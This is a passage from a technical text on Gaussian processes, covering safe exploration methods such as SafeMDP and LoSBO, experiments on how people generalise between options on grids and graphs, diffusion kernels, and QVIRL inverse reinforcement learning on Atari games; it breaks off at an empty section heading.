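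1. **Safe.** The theory assumes a known limit L on how fast the safety value changes with distance. Suppose the lower end of the interval at cell 0 is 1, the threshold is −0.5 and L is 1 per cell. Cell 1 passes, because its value is at least 0. Cell 2 fails, because its value could be −1.
2. **Reachable.** One action leads to it from a state in the current set.
3. **Returnable.** The agent can get back to the current set through states that have passed the safety test.

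Without the last test, an agent could walk into a dead end where every available action is unsafe.

The agent then looks for states in the set where a good reading could add new states to it. It picks the most uncertain of these, takes the shortest safe path there, measures the safety value and updates the Gaussian process. It stops when the intervals at such states are narrow enough.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They assume the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

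### The rover experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation using real elevation data from a camera orbiting Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares, and the rover could move in four directions. It started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the area had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could not get out of if it entered.

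The researchers modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30°. The safety value of a step was the height of the old square minus the height of the new one. They set the threshold at a slope of 25° to leave a margin, so a step was unsafe if it climbed more than 0.47 metres. Going down was always allowed, which is why the return test mattered at the crater.

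The Gaussian process models the terrain heights, with a Matérn 5/2 kernel, a length scale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and a noise standard deviation of 0.075 metres. The safety values are differences between heights, so they follow a Gaussian process too. With these settings, the height change over one metre has a prior standard deviation of 0.89 metres. Before any readings, a one-metre step therefore has about a 30% chance, under the model, of being too steep to climb. Doubling the length scale would lower that chance to 15%.

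The researchers compared SafeMDP with four simpler methods. Each ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe action |
| Most uncertain safe step, without looking for ways to expand the set | No unsafe action, but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return test | Soon got stuck |
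| No safety test | Crossed the edge of the crater and then attempted an unsafe action |
| Random steps | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the rover needed both the safety test and the return test. But it covers a single piece of terrain, and it doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers set β to a constant 2 instead of using the theorem's formula. With β = 2, the interval formula as printed gives only 1.4 standard deviations each way. A step that barely passed would have about an 8% chance of falling below the threshold even if the prior were exactly right, although the margin between 25° and 30° gives some protection.

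Turchetta and colleagues say that the constant is meant to provide safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. If each of 525 iterations had an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of completing all of them without a violation would be only 0.5%.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* reports that the hyperparameters had to be tuned to get both safety and good exploration on a one-metre grid. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked where the length scale comes from if nobody knows the heights, and how sensitive safety is to it. A real rover, unlike a simulated one, cannot fail a few times while somebody adjusts the length scale. A designer could estimate it from maps of similar terrain, but this assumes that the new terrain is equally smooth.

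### How a long length scale makes a cell look safe

Suppose the safety values in the corridor follow a Gaussian process with ℓ = 1, and the agent measures a value of 1 at cell 0, without noise. The threshold is −0.5. The agent accepts a cell if the posterior mean minus two standard deviations is above the threshold. For cell 2, the result depends on the length scale that the designer assumed:

| Assumed length scale | Mean and standard deviation at cell 2 | Lower end of interval | Calculated chance that cell 2 is unsafe |
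|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.14, 0.99 | −1.85 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.88, 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.2% |

With ℓ = 4, the agent accepts cell 2 and believes that the risk is 0.2%. The real risk is 26%.

A careful agent might measure cell 1 on the way, but the extra data can make its false confidence worse. If the reading there is 0.9, the standard deviation at cell 2 shrinks to 0.08 under the wrong length scale, and the predicted value is nearly 15 standard deviations above the threshold, although the real chance that cell 2 is unsafe is still 12%.

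Widening the confidence intervals doesn't reliably fix a length scale that is too long. On a continuous line, a single bump with a length scale of 1 has an infinite norm under a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 4, so no finite bound B on the norm would be correct. A length scale that is too short is less dangerous, because a function smoother than the kernel assumes still has a finite norm, and the agent mostly loses time by being too cautious.

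Estimating the length scale during exploration is also risky. The agent starts where conditions are good, often on level ground, as the rover does. Readings there are nearly constant, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the length scale tends towards infinity, and the agent would be most confident in its predictions just before it reached the crater.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports the same trade-off when adjusting an antenna's tilt and beam width. Changing the length scale widened the region the algorithm judged safe, which increased exploration but also the risk of choosing unsafe settings.

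### Testing the guarantee

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm for choosing inputs such as controller settings when every input must keep an unknown function above a threshold. SafeOpt uses the same kind of intervals but can jump from any safe input to any other. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined whether its guarantee holds in practice. They found that all the implementations they knew of, including the Mars study, had replaced the theoretical intervals with a rule of thumb, such as a constant β, and so had lost the guarantee.

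To measure the consequences, they generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. For the theoretical intervals, they used a newer formula that gives much tighter intervals than the one in the Mars paper, with δ = 0.01. Performance is measured on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

| Version | Could not start exploring | Runs with violations | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
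|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With a norm bound of 2.5, more than one run in eight has a violation for the worst function, although the average rate is below the permitted 1%. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, so a low average does not satisfy it.

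In another test, Fiedler and colleagues kept the correct norm but made the length scale of a Matérn kernel four times too long. Violations occurred in 12.57% of runs. A length scale five times too short slowed exploration instead. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn 3/2 kernel made almost no difference when the length scale was right, so at least in these tests the length scale mattered more than the choice of kernel.

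Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Readings don't supply one either. Noise-free values of 1 at cell 0 and −1 at cell 3 prove that the norm is at least 1.42, but it could be much larger because the function could take any values between and beyond those cells. The problem is still open in practice. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that many safe methods fix the hyperparameters in advance, and that it is not always clear how to determine them for a truly unknown function.

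### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety test altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, accepts a new input x if

y − E − L · d ≥ h

where y is a reading at an earlier input, E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the steepest possible slope and d is the distance from the earlier input to x. If L and E are right, the algorithm never chooses an unsafe input. The Gaussian process only decides which of the safe inputs to try next, so a bad length scale can waste time but can't cause a violation.

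LoSBO had no violations on the same 100 functions. It failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. But the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which a user who doesn't know the function cannot do. Estimating L from readings would first require safe readings.

An engineer can at least reason about a slope, unlike a norm. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version of their paper that the exact limit is rarely known and that a very cautious one inhibits exploration. On the corridor's cliff, where the value drops by 10 between neighbouring cells, L must be at least 10, so a reading must be at least 10 above the threshold before the agent can take a step. If the safety value jumps, as when a robot arm hits an obstacle, no finite L is large enough. The noise must also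 have a known maximum, which excludes the Gaussian noise of the standard model.

### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm bound but estimates it during exploration. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates their norms and uses one of the largest as the bound. If the true norm came from the same distribution as these 1,000, it would have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding them all. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only make the bound more cautious.

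The bound was too low for 2 of 200 test functions. In an example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with a bound of 1 and failed to find the maximum in time with a bound of 25. The new algorithm found the maximum safely. It also improved controllers in six simulated tasks without a violation, and tuned a real pendulum's controller over 30 iterations using only safe settings.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the unknown function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody can check this, because the function comes from nature, and that they are in effect putting a prior on it. The test functions were random sums of bumps, so the assumption was nearly true for them. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only about an 89% probability of a safe run, and this guarantee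 holds with 99% confidence.

The designer still chooses the kernel and its length scale. In most of the experiments, the length scale was 0.1 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. If the length scale is too long, the random functions will be too smooth and may all lack the drop that makes the next input unsafe.

An earlier method by Berkenkamp and others (2019) gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound until the model is flexible enough to include the true function. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this method gives no safety guarantee and no way to know when the model is flexible enough. An agent on the edge of a crater would need the shorter length scale before its next step.

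*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculates the intervals differently and proves safety for each iteration, but the proof still requires at least one safe setting to start from.

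## How people generalise between options on grids and graphs

In the Mars experiment, the researchers tuned the rover's length scale by hand. People searching for rewards also have to judge how far one result generalises to nearby options. We can estimate the length scale a person seems to use by fitting a Gaussian process to their choices.

In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) asked 241 people, recruited online, to click on tiles that hid different numbers of points. Each tile is a state in the sense used so far, except that people could go from any tile to any other.

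### Searching for points with too few clicks

Wu (2019), in *Guided by generalization and uncertainty*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the fullest account of the three experiments:

| Experiment | People | Tiles | Clicks per round | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 30 in a row | 5 or 10 | Drawn from a Gaussian process |
| 2 | 80 | 121 in a square | 20 or 40 | Drawn from a Gaussian process |
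| 3 | 80 | 121 in a square | 20 or 40 | Crop yields from real fields |

In the first two experiments, the researchers drew the rewards using a squared exponential kernel. Each participant saw either only rough grids, with a length scale of 1, or only smooth grids, with a length scale of 2. Rewards on neighbouring tiles had a correlation of 0.61 on the rough grids and 0.88 on the smooth ones.

Participants first saw four fully revealed grids. Each round then started with one revealed tile, and participants could click new tiles or click old ones again, with slightly different rewards each time. The highest reward differed between rounds, so participants couldn't be sure they had found it. Half of them earned money based on their average reward, and half based on the best single tile they found.

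People earned more on smooth grids than on rough ones, as expected if they used neighbouring tiles as evidence. Having twice as many clicks did not raise their average reward. People paid for their average reward found best tiles as good as those found by people paid for their best tile.

### From a reward model to a predicted click

The model predicts each click in three steps. It first computes the posterior mean and standard deviation of every tile's reward from the tiles the person has seen. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty:

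value of tile s = mean at s + β · standard deviation at s

With β = 0.5, a tile with an expected reward of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 has a value of 65, slightly higher than the 64.5 of a tile with an expected reward of 64 and a standard deviation of 1. Finally, the person clicks tile s with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). They nearly always pick the tile with the highest value when τ is small, and click almost at random when τ is large.

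The researchers fitted the length scale ℓ, the bonus β and the randomness τ separately for each person. They left out each round in turn, found the values that made the person's clicks in the other rounds of the same length most probable, and used those values to predict the clicks in the left-out round. The fitted ℓ is therefore the length scale that best explains the person's clicks, which can differ from the one that best explains the rewards, as found by maximising the marginal likelihood.

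The researchers compared 27 models. The main alternative, option learning, has an independent prior for each tile, so it learns nothing about a tile nobody has clicked on. The researchers combined both kinds of learning with six rules for choosing, including rules based on expected reward alone and on uncertainty alone. The remaining models described simple habits, such as staying near the last tile.

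People tended to stay near the last tile they clicked, so most models also had a "localised" version that divides each tile's value by its distance from that tile.

### How well the model predicted clicks

The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is as good as guessing and 1 is perfect. All the learning models in this table include the uncertainty bonus.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
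|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian process, localised | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Option learning | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Option learning, localised | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Staying near the last tile, no learning | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.29 with 30 tiles means the model gave a typical probability of 9% to the tiles people clicked, compared with 3% for guessing. With 121 tiles, a score of 0.38 means about 5%, compared with 0.8%.

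The first experiment gives the clearest support for generalisation. Among the 12 models in the main comparison, the Gaussian process was best for 56 of the 81 people, and its localised version was best for another 10. On the square grids, a tendency to choose nearby options accounts for most of the accuracy. The localised Gaussian process was the best model for 61 of 80 people in Experiment 2 and 48 of 80 in Experiment 3. However, its average lead over localised option learning was slight in Experiment 2 and negligible in Experiment 3.

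Simulated searches, run with parameters fitted to people's choices, separate the models better than predictions of the next click do. The Gaussian process found good tiles about as quickly as people did. Option learning, which treats tiles as independent, can predict where people click next but cannot match their rewards, and in Experiment 2 it did little better than random clicking.

To check whether the Gaussian process model came out ahead only because it is more flexible, Wu and colleagues simulated clicks from each model and ran the same comparison on them. In Experiment 1, the procedure correctly identified 71 of 81 simulated option learners but only 41 of 81 simulated Gaussian process learners, so its errors mostly favoured option learning.

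### Length scales that are too short

The fitted length scales were shorter than the true ones:

| | True length scale | Median fitted length scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, rough | 1 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1, smooth | 2 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 2, rough | 1 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2, smooth | 2 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 3, crop yields | None specified | 0.68 |

A length scale of 0.5 gives neighbouring tiles a correlation of 0.14, whereas the true correlation on a smooth grid is 0.88. Wu calls this undergeneralisation. People with smooth grids also generalised hardly any further than people with rough ones, even though both groups had seen four complete examples.

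Inferring a length scale from a person's clicks requires assuming how that person handles uncertainty, and the estimates change with that assumption. Removing the uncertainty bonus raises the median length scale from 0.5 to 1.94 in Experiment 1, and from 0.76 to 14.4 for the localised model in Experiment 2. The versions without the bonus predict clicks much worse (0.16 against 0.29 in Experiment 1, and 0.23 against 0.38 in Experiment 2), so the shorter length scales are more credible.

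The researchers also simulated people with known length scales and checked whether the fitting procedure recovered them. The rank correlations between true and recovered values were 0.66 to 0.77. This is good evidence that the procedure can rank people by how far they generalise. It is weaker evidence that the estimated length scales are the right size, because halving every estimate would leave the rank correlations unchanged.

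In a field study in museums, children generalised even less than adults. They were also more eager to explore uncertain tiles, but their clicks were not reliably more random.

### People can learn a length scale for each place

Perhaps length scales of 1 and 2 were too similar for people to bother adjusting. In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues tested a much larger contrast. They had 274 people search for truffles in two forests, one with a length scale of 2 and the other with a length scale of 16, identified by background colour. Each round had 225 cells and 30 clicks. This time people adjusted, with longer fitted length scales in the smoother forest.

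The last experiment tested whether people were only judging each grid's smoothness as they went along. It ended with grids that had only two open cells, and people had to predict the reward of a third. As in the corridor, two rewards give little information about the length scale, and the researchers picked pairs that fitted both length scales about equally well. People's predictions still depended on the background colour. They stayed closer to the reward of the nearest open cell when the grid had the colour of the smooth forest. People had learned which length scale goes with which place and could reuse it before they had seen enough rewards to estimate it.

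Not everybody adjusted how strongly they generalised to suit each forest. The fitted length scales fell into two clusters, possibly because some people treated both forests as the same kind of place. People who generalised more strongly in the smooth forest also tended to score lower there (a correlation of −0.21), although Goetmaeckers and colleagues had chosen the forests so that adjusting should raise scores. The researchers suggest that those people may have lost points while trying out different strategies. The individual estimates are also noisy. Fitting odd and even rounds separately gave a reliability for the length scale as low as 0.28 in some conditions.

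### When assuming too short a length scale helps

Undergeneralisation can improve search. Wu and colleagues simulated searchers whose assumed length scale differed from the true one. In the most general test, the search area was a continuous square with sides of length 1, and both length scales ranged from 0.1 to 1. Searchers who assumed too short a length scale mostly did better than those who assumed one that was too long, and some did better than those who assumed the correct one. On average, the best assumed length scale was about 0.21 shorter than the true one, and the advantage grew as the search went on.

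That average of 0.21 does not apply directly to the people in the experiments. A length scale of 2 on the 11 by 11 grid corresponds to 0.2 in the unit square, so subtracting 0.21 would take it below zero. The researchers therefore repeated the simulations with the exact designs of the first two experiments. A short length scale could still help there, but mainly early on (within the first five clicks in Experiment 1). On the crop fields, performance mostly peaked within the range of length scales fitted to people.

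The likely reason is the same false confidence that made long length scales dangerous for the rover. A searcher who assumes too long a length scale gives unvisited places too small an exploration bonus and may never look there. Too short a length scale keeps the bonus high, so the searcher wastes some clicks but keeps learning. The benefit is limited to finding good options, and someone who had to estimate the reward of every tile would gain nothing from the wrong length scale.

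### Similar stripes instead of nearby tiles

Options can also be similar in features other than position. In a later experiment, the same research group had 129 people do two versions of the search, usually about a day apart. In one version, people searched positions on an 8 by 8 grid. In the other, they saw a single patch of blurred stripes and used the arrow keys to change the stripes' tilt and spacing, with eight settings for each. Patches with similar tilts and spacings had similar rewards. Before each search, people practised until they could match patches or positions with at least 90% accuracy.

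Both tasks were modelled with the same Gaussian process, using a squared exponential kernel over the two coordinates in the spatial task and the two stripe settings in the stripe task. The designers therefore treated one step of tilt as equal to one step of spacing. The Gaussian process predicted clicks better than option learning did for 93 people in the spatial task and 85 in the stripe task, although the average gain in accuracy was small in both.

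The fitted length scales did not differ reliably between the tasks, and in both they were shorter than the true values of 2 and 4. People explored differently with stripes, where they had a smaller uncertainty bonus and clicked more randomly. When the researchers asked them to estimate the rewards of ten options they had not tried, their estimates and their confidence were equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference in exploration apparently did not come from poorer knowledge of the rewards.

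People who did the spatial task first did better on the stripe task, but doing the stripe task first did not help with the spatial task. Using a real map first may make it easier to think of the stripes' tilt and spacing as a map.

### The diffusion kernel

On a subway network, two stations are close if trains connect them, whatever the distance above ground. Risi Kondor and John Lafferty proposed a kernel for such cases in 2002. It starts from a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of joined nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that lists how many neighbours each node has. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and the diffusion kernel is

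K = exp(−αL)

where exp is the matrix exponential, I − αL + α²L²/2 − …, and α plays the part of the length scale.

If one unit of heat starts at one node and flows along the edges for a time α, the entry of K for that node and a second node is the amount of heat that has reached the second. At α = 0 no heat has moved, so the rewards are independent. As α grows, the heat evens out and all rewards approach perfect correlation.

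For three nodes in a chain, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Three patterns keep their shape when L acts on them: (1, 1, 1) is multiplied by 0, (1, 0, −1) by 1, and (1, −2, 1) by 3. Under K, the multipliers are therefore 1, exp(−α) and exp(−3α). One unit of heat on the first node is the sum

(1, 0, 0) = ⅓ (1, 1, 1) + ½ (1, 0, −1) + ⅙ (1, −2, 1)

With α = 1, the heat left on that node is ⅓ + 0.368/2 + 0.050/6, or 0.53. The other entries follow in the same way:

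| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Node 2 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Node 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

In a chain of three nodes, the correlation between rewards is 0.72 for neighbours and 0.30 for the two ends. After a noise-free reward of 1 at node 1, the model predicts 0.60 at node 2 and 0.30 at node 3. The prior variance is lower at node 2 because it has two neighbours, while each end node has only one.

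The multipliers are always positive, so the diffusion kernel is valid on any graph. This avoids the problem in the Junction environment, where the squared exponential of the shortest-path distance gave a negative variance. As a regular grid gets finer, the diffusion kernel approaches the squared exponential, so Wu treats the earlier grid experiments as a special case of search on graphs.

### What a wall does

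In a square of four cells, labelled A, B, C and D in order around it, A and D are neighbours when there are no walls. The diffusion kernel with α = 1 then gives their rewards a correlation of 0.76. If a wall separates A from D, the only route between them is through B and C, so the graph becomes a chain of four cells and the correlation drops to 0.08. A squared exponential kernel on the coordinates with ℓ = 1 gives 0.61 in both cases, because the wall does not change the coordinates.

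The right kernel depends on where the rewards come from. Passengers travel and infections spread along connections, so a wall between two places can make their rewards differ. If the reward is soil quality, it is probably much the same on both sides of a garden wall.

### Subway maps and a graph with 64 options

The research group tested the diffusion kernel on people in two experiments published in 2021. In one, 100 people saw subway maps with nine stations and the number of passengers at three, five or seven of them. They predicted the number at another station and rated their confidence.

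The two alternative models were simple averaging rules. One averages the numbers at the nearest few stations where they are known, and the other averages all known numbers within a certain number of stops. The Gaussian process was the best predictor for 68 of the 100 people. Its uncertainty was also higher for stations where people said they were less confident, whereas the averaging rules make no predictions about confidence. The fitted α was again well below the true value of 2.

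In the other experiment, 98 people had 25 clicks per round to search for rewards on graphs with 64 nodes. The researchers made each graph by removing 40% of the edges from an 8 by 8 grid. People tended to click close by on the graph after a high reward and further away after a low one.

The results were less decisive this time. The Gaussian process was the best model for 34 people, option learning for 27, and the two averaging rules for the remaining 37. The Gaussian process better described people who earned more. In simulations, every model earned less than people did, but the Gaussian process came closest. It predicted people's reward estimates for unvisited nodes about as well as one of the averaging rules, but only the Gaussian process could predict their confidence. Option learning is equally uncertain about every unvisited node.

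The software that drew these graphs tends to put connected nodes near each other, so people who went by distance on the screen would often have been right. The graphs therefore only partly separate the effect of connections from that of distance. The model also requires the graph to be known in advance. These people could see every edge, but somebody walking through an unfamiliar building has to learn the connections too.

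### States that lead to the same places

The researchers link the diffusion kernel to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The successor representation describes each state by how often an agent starting there can expect to visit every other state, with later visits discounted, so two states are similar if they lead to the same places.

Suppose an agent wanders at random along the three-node chain, with γ = 0.9. The expected visits to nodes 1, 2 and 3 are:

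| Starting point | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 3.13 | 4.74 | 2.13 |
| Node 2 | 2.37 | 5.26 | 2.37 |
| Node 3 | 2.13 | 4.74 | 3.13 |

This table is not a kernel, because it is not symmetric. An agent that starts at node 1 visits node 2 twice as often as an agent that starts at node 2 visits node 1, since node 2 has twice as many neighbours. Dividing each column by its node's number of neighbours makes the table symmetric. The result is the inverse of D − γA, which is a valid kernel, and as γ approaches 1, D − γA approaches the graph Laplacian L. Both kernels are therefore based on the same matrix. In this example, the successor kernel gives neighbours a correlation of 0.82 and the two end nodes a correlation of 0.68.

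The match between the successor representation and the diffusion kernel depends on the agent moving at random. An agent heading for a destination visits different states, which changes its successor representation but not the diffusion kernel. The successor representation is also designed to predict returns rather than the reward of a single state, and its basic form doesn't include uncertainty estimates.

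Neuroscientists have suggested that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, stores something like a successor representation. The hippocampus is also active when people reason about concepts, which is one reason the researchers expected similar results for positions and stripes.

### Do people really compute a Gaussian process?

Many procedures could produce the same clicks, so a Gaussian process model can fit a person's clicks well even if the person does not invert a covariance matrix. A score of 0.38 also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

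The researchers' best evidence for the model comes from testing it on data it had not been fitted to. They used the length scales estimated from people's clicks to predict their judgements about options they had never tried, and how confident they would be in those judgements. The predictions were far from perfect but clearly better than chance for positions, stripes and graphs. A simple neural network can compute the model's posterior mean, which is a weighted sum of similarities to options already seen.

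Wu leaves a theory of the mental steps behind generalisation, including limits on memory and attention, to future work. Averaging a few similar cases is one obvious candidate, because it did well on the 64-node graphs. Its main weakness was that it could not account for confidence, because the versions tested did not estimate uncertainty. The researchers suggest building averaging rules that do.

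## Rewards for Atari games from pixels

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use a method they call QVIRL to learn rewards for two Atari games from expert demonstrations. Its Gaussian process prior has a kernel that compares images. Each state is a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Hardly any single pixel means much by itself, whereas the tiles, stripes and subway stations in the search experiments each had one or two features that mattered.

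### From action values to rewards

GPIRL, the method tested on object world, has to solve for the value of every state each time it changes the reward function. That is hopeless for a video game. QVIRL works in the opposite direction. It starts from Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and calculates the reward from it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

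The maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation, solved for the reward. Computing rewards from values takes one subtraction and avoids the full round of planning needed to compute values from rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which also computes rewards from values but draws random samples from the posterior. It is accurate on small problems but too slow for large ones. QVIRL instead uses variational inference, which picks a convenient family of distributions and adjusts the parameters until the distribution resembles the posterior.

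The family of distributions is Gaussian. For each state and action, a neural network produces a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, and a four-number embedding. A squared exponential kernel on the embeddings gives the correlations between Q-values.

The variance of the rewards depends strongly on those correlations. Suppose only one action is possible in the next state, both action values have a variance of 1, and γ = 0.9. The variance of the reward is then 1 + 0.81 − 1.8ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two values. It is 1.81 if the values are independent and 0.10 if ρ = 0.95.

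When there are several next actions, QVIRL approximates the maximum of their values, which is not Gaussian, by a Gaussian with nearly the same mean and variance, using a method Charles Clark published in 1961. For example, if two next actions have independent Gaussian values with mean 4 and variance 1, the larger value has a mean of 4.56 and a variance of 0.68. With a discount factor of 0.9, a current action value of 5 then implies an expected reward of 0.89. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses only the next action with the highest mean. In this example it would give 5 − 0.9 × 4, or 1.4, which is too high because the shortcut ignores the chance that the other action is better.

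The likelihood model makes an action's probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. QVIRL averages this probability over its uncertainty about Q. If β = 2 and one of two actions has an expected advantage of 1 over the other, the model gives that action a probability of 88% when the advantage is certain, but about 79% when the advantage has a standard deviation of 1.

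### The penalty for departing from the prior

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the negative log probability of the expert's actions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between QVIRL's distribution over rewards and the prior, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. For a single state, if QVIRL gives the reward a mean μ and variance s² and the prior gives it m and v, the divergence is

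½ [ s²/v + (μ − m)²/v − 1 + ln(v/s²) ]

For several states, the matrix of prior covariances replaces v, and the term with μ − m has the form of the data-fit term in the log marginal likelihood, with its sign reversed. A smooth prior therefore penalizes explanations of the expert's actions that give similar states opposite rewards, as with the two cells of the corridor.

The program can calculate the divergence over all states at once in a gridworld, but in a larger environment it uses small random batches. Each batch contains some of the expert's steps and, if available, steps by other policies, so that the prior also applies to states the expert never visited.

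### Three kinds of prior

| Environment | Prior mean | Kernel | Source of the hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | −1 | Independent for each state, standard deviation 3 | Set by the designers and fixed |
| Lunar Lander | −1 | Squared exponential with ARD, standard deviation 50 | Started from the demonstrations and designers' choices, then trained |
| Highway | −1 | The same, standard deviation 1 | The same |
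| Atari | 0 | Action kernel times a mix of four image kernels, standard deviation 0.5 | Set by hand or by the median heuristic, then fixed |

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land between two flags. Eight numbers describe its position, speed, tilt and leg contacts, and four more indicate which of four actions it takes. In Highway, 25 numbers describe the agent's car and the four nearest cars, and the agent has five actions. The program standardises each feature using its mean and standard deviation in the demonstrations.

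Each feature's length scale starts at the root mean square of its change from one step to the next along the expert's trajectories. This is sensible for one feature, but the squared exponential kernel adds up the squared changes of all the features. With 12 features, the rewards of two states separated by a step of average size have a correlation of exp(−6), or 0.002, so they are nearly independent under the starting prior. In Highway, with 30 features, the correlation is exp(−15), or 0.0000003. Multiplying every length scale by the square root of the number of features, as in the rule for Bayesian optimisation, would raise both correlations to 0.61. Training can lengthen the scales, but Bajgar and colleagues do not report the trained values.

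### What two game screens have in common

The Atari kernel is

k((s, a), (s′, a′)) = 0.5² · k_A(a, a′) · Σⱼ αⱼ kⱼ(s, s′)

where the αⱼ are the weights of the image kernels. Since k_A multiplies the rest, two situations are similar only if both the screens and the actions are. The action kernel compares the direction of movement and whether the player fires, so "left and fire" is closer to "left" than to "right". A small extra term increases the covariance when the actions are exactly the same.

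| Image kernel | Weight in Pong | Screens that count as similar |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 0.45 | The same shapes in the same places, compared in squares of 8 by 8 pixels |
| Motion | 0.45 | The same changes between successive frames, such as a ball moving the same way |
| Coarse layout | 0.05 | Similar average brightness in each large region |
| Pixels | 0.05 | Similar brightness pixel by pixel |

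For Space Invaders, the designers used a finer grid of regions for the layout kernel because the enemies are spread across the screen. They list only three weights for the four kernels: 0.25, 0.35 and 0.05. If the weights add up to 1, as they do for Pong, the missing weight is 0.35.

Most of a Pong screen is background, which is a problem for the patch kernel. Each frame contains 400 overlapping squares, and a ball one pixel wide touches at most four of them. Two frames that differ only in the position of the ball therefore match in at least 392 squares. If the kernel averages over the squares, the similarity of the frames is at least 0.98. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, their rewards typically differ by only about 0.1 under the prior. Yet the position of the ball decides who scores, and a point changes the reward by 1. The motion kernel can help when the ball moves differently in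 the two screens, but it also compares mostly empty squares.

### Calibration in gridworlds

To test the error bars, the researchers generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps. They compared the results with 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, which they treated as the correct posterior.

The main competitor was AVRIL, an earlier variational method that Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AVRIL keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values. A constraint links the two, and the designer chooses its strength. Chan and van der Schaar describe their prior as a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1, but specify no kernel.

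| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though the researchers had tuned its constraint on ten other grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. On a separate nine-cell grid, raising the constraint's strength from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank nearly all the error bars to almost nothing, and lowering it to 0.1 left the posterior almost the same as the prior.

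QVIRL's coverage of 0.90 is weak evidence that it approximates the posterior well, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the distribution they used as the prior. A program that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also cover about 90% of the true rewards, and its average log density would be −2.52, only slightly worse than that of QVIRL or ValueWalk. The demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 cells, and most rewards remained very uncertain. QVIRL's smaller distance from ValueWalk and the quality of its policies are stronger evidence. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 100, planning with the mean reward scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL.

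### Landing, driving and playing

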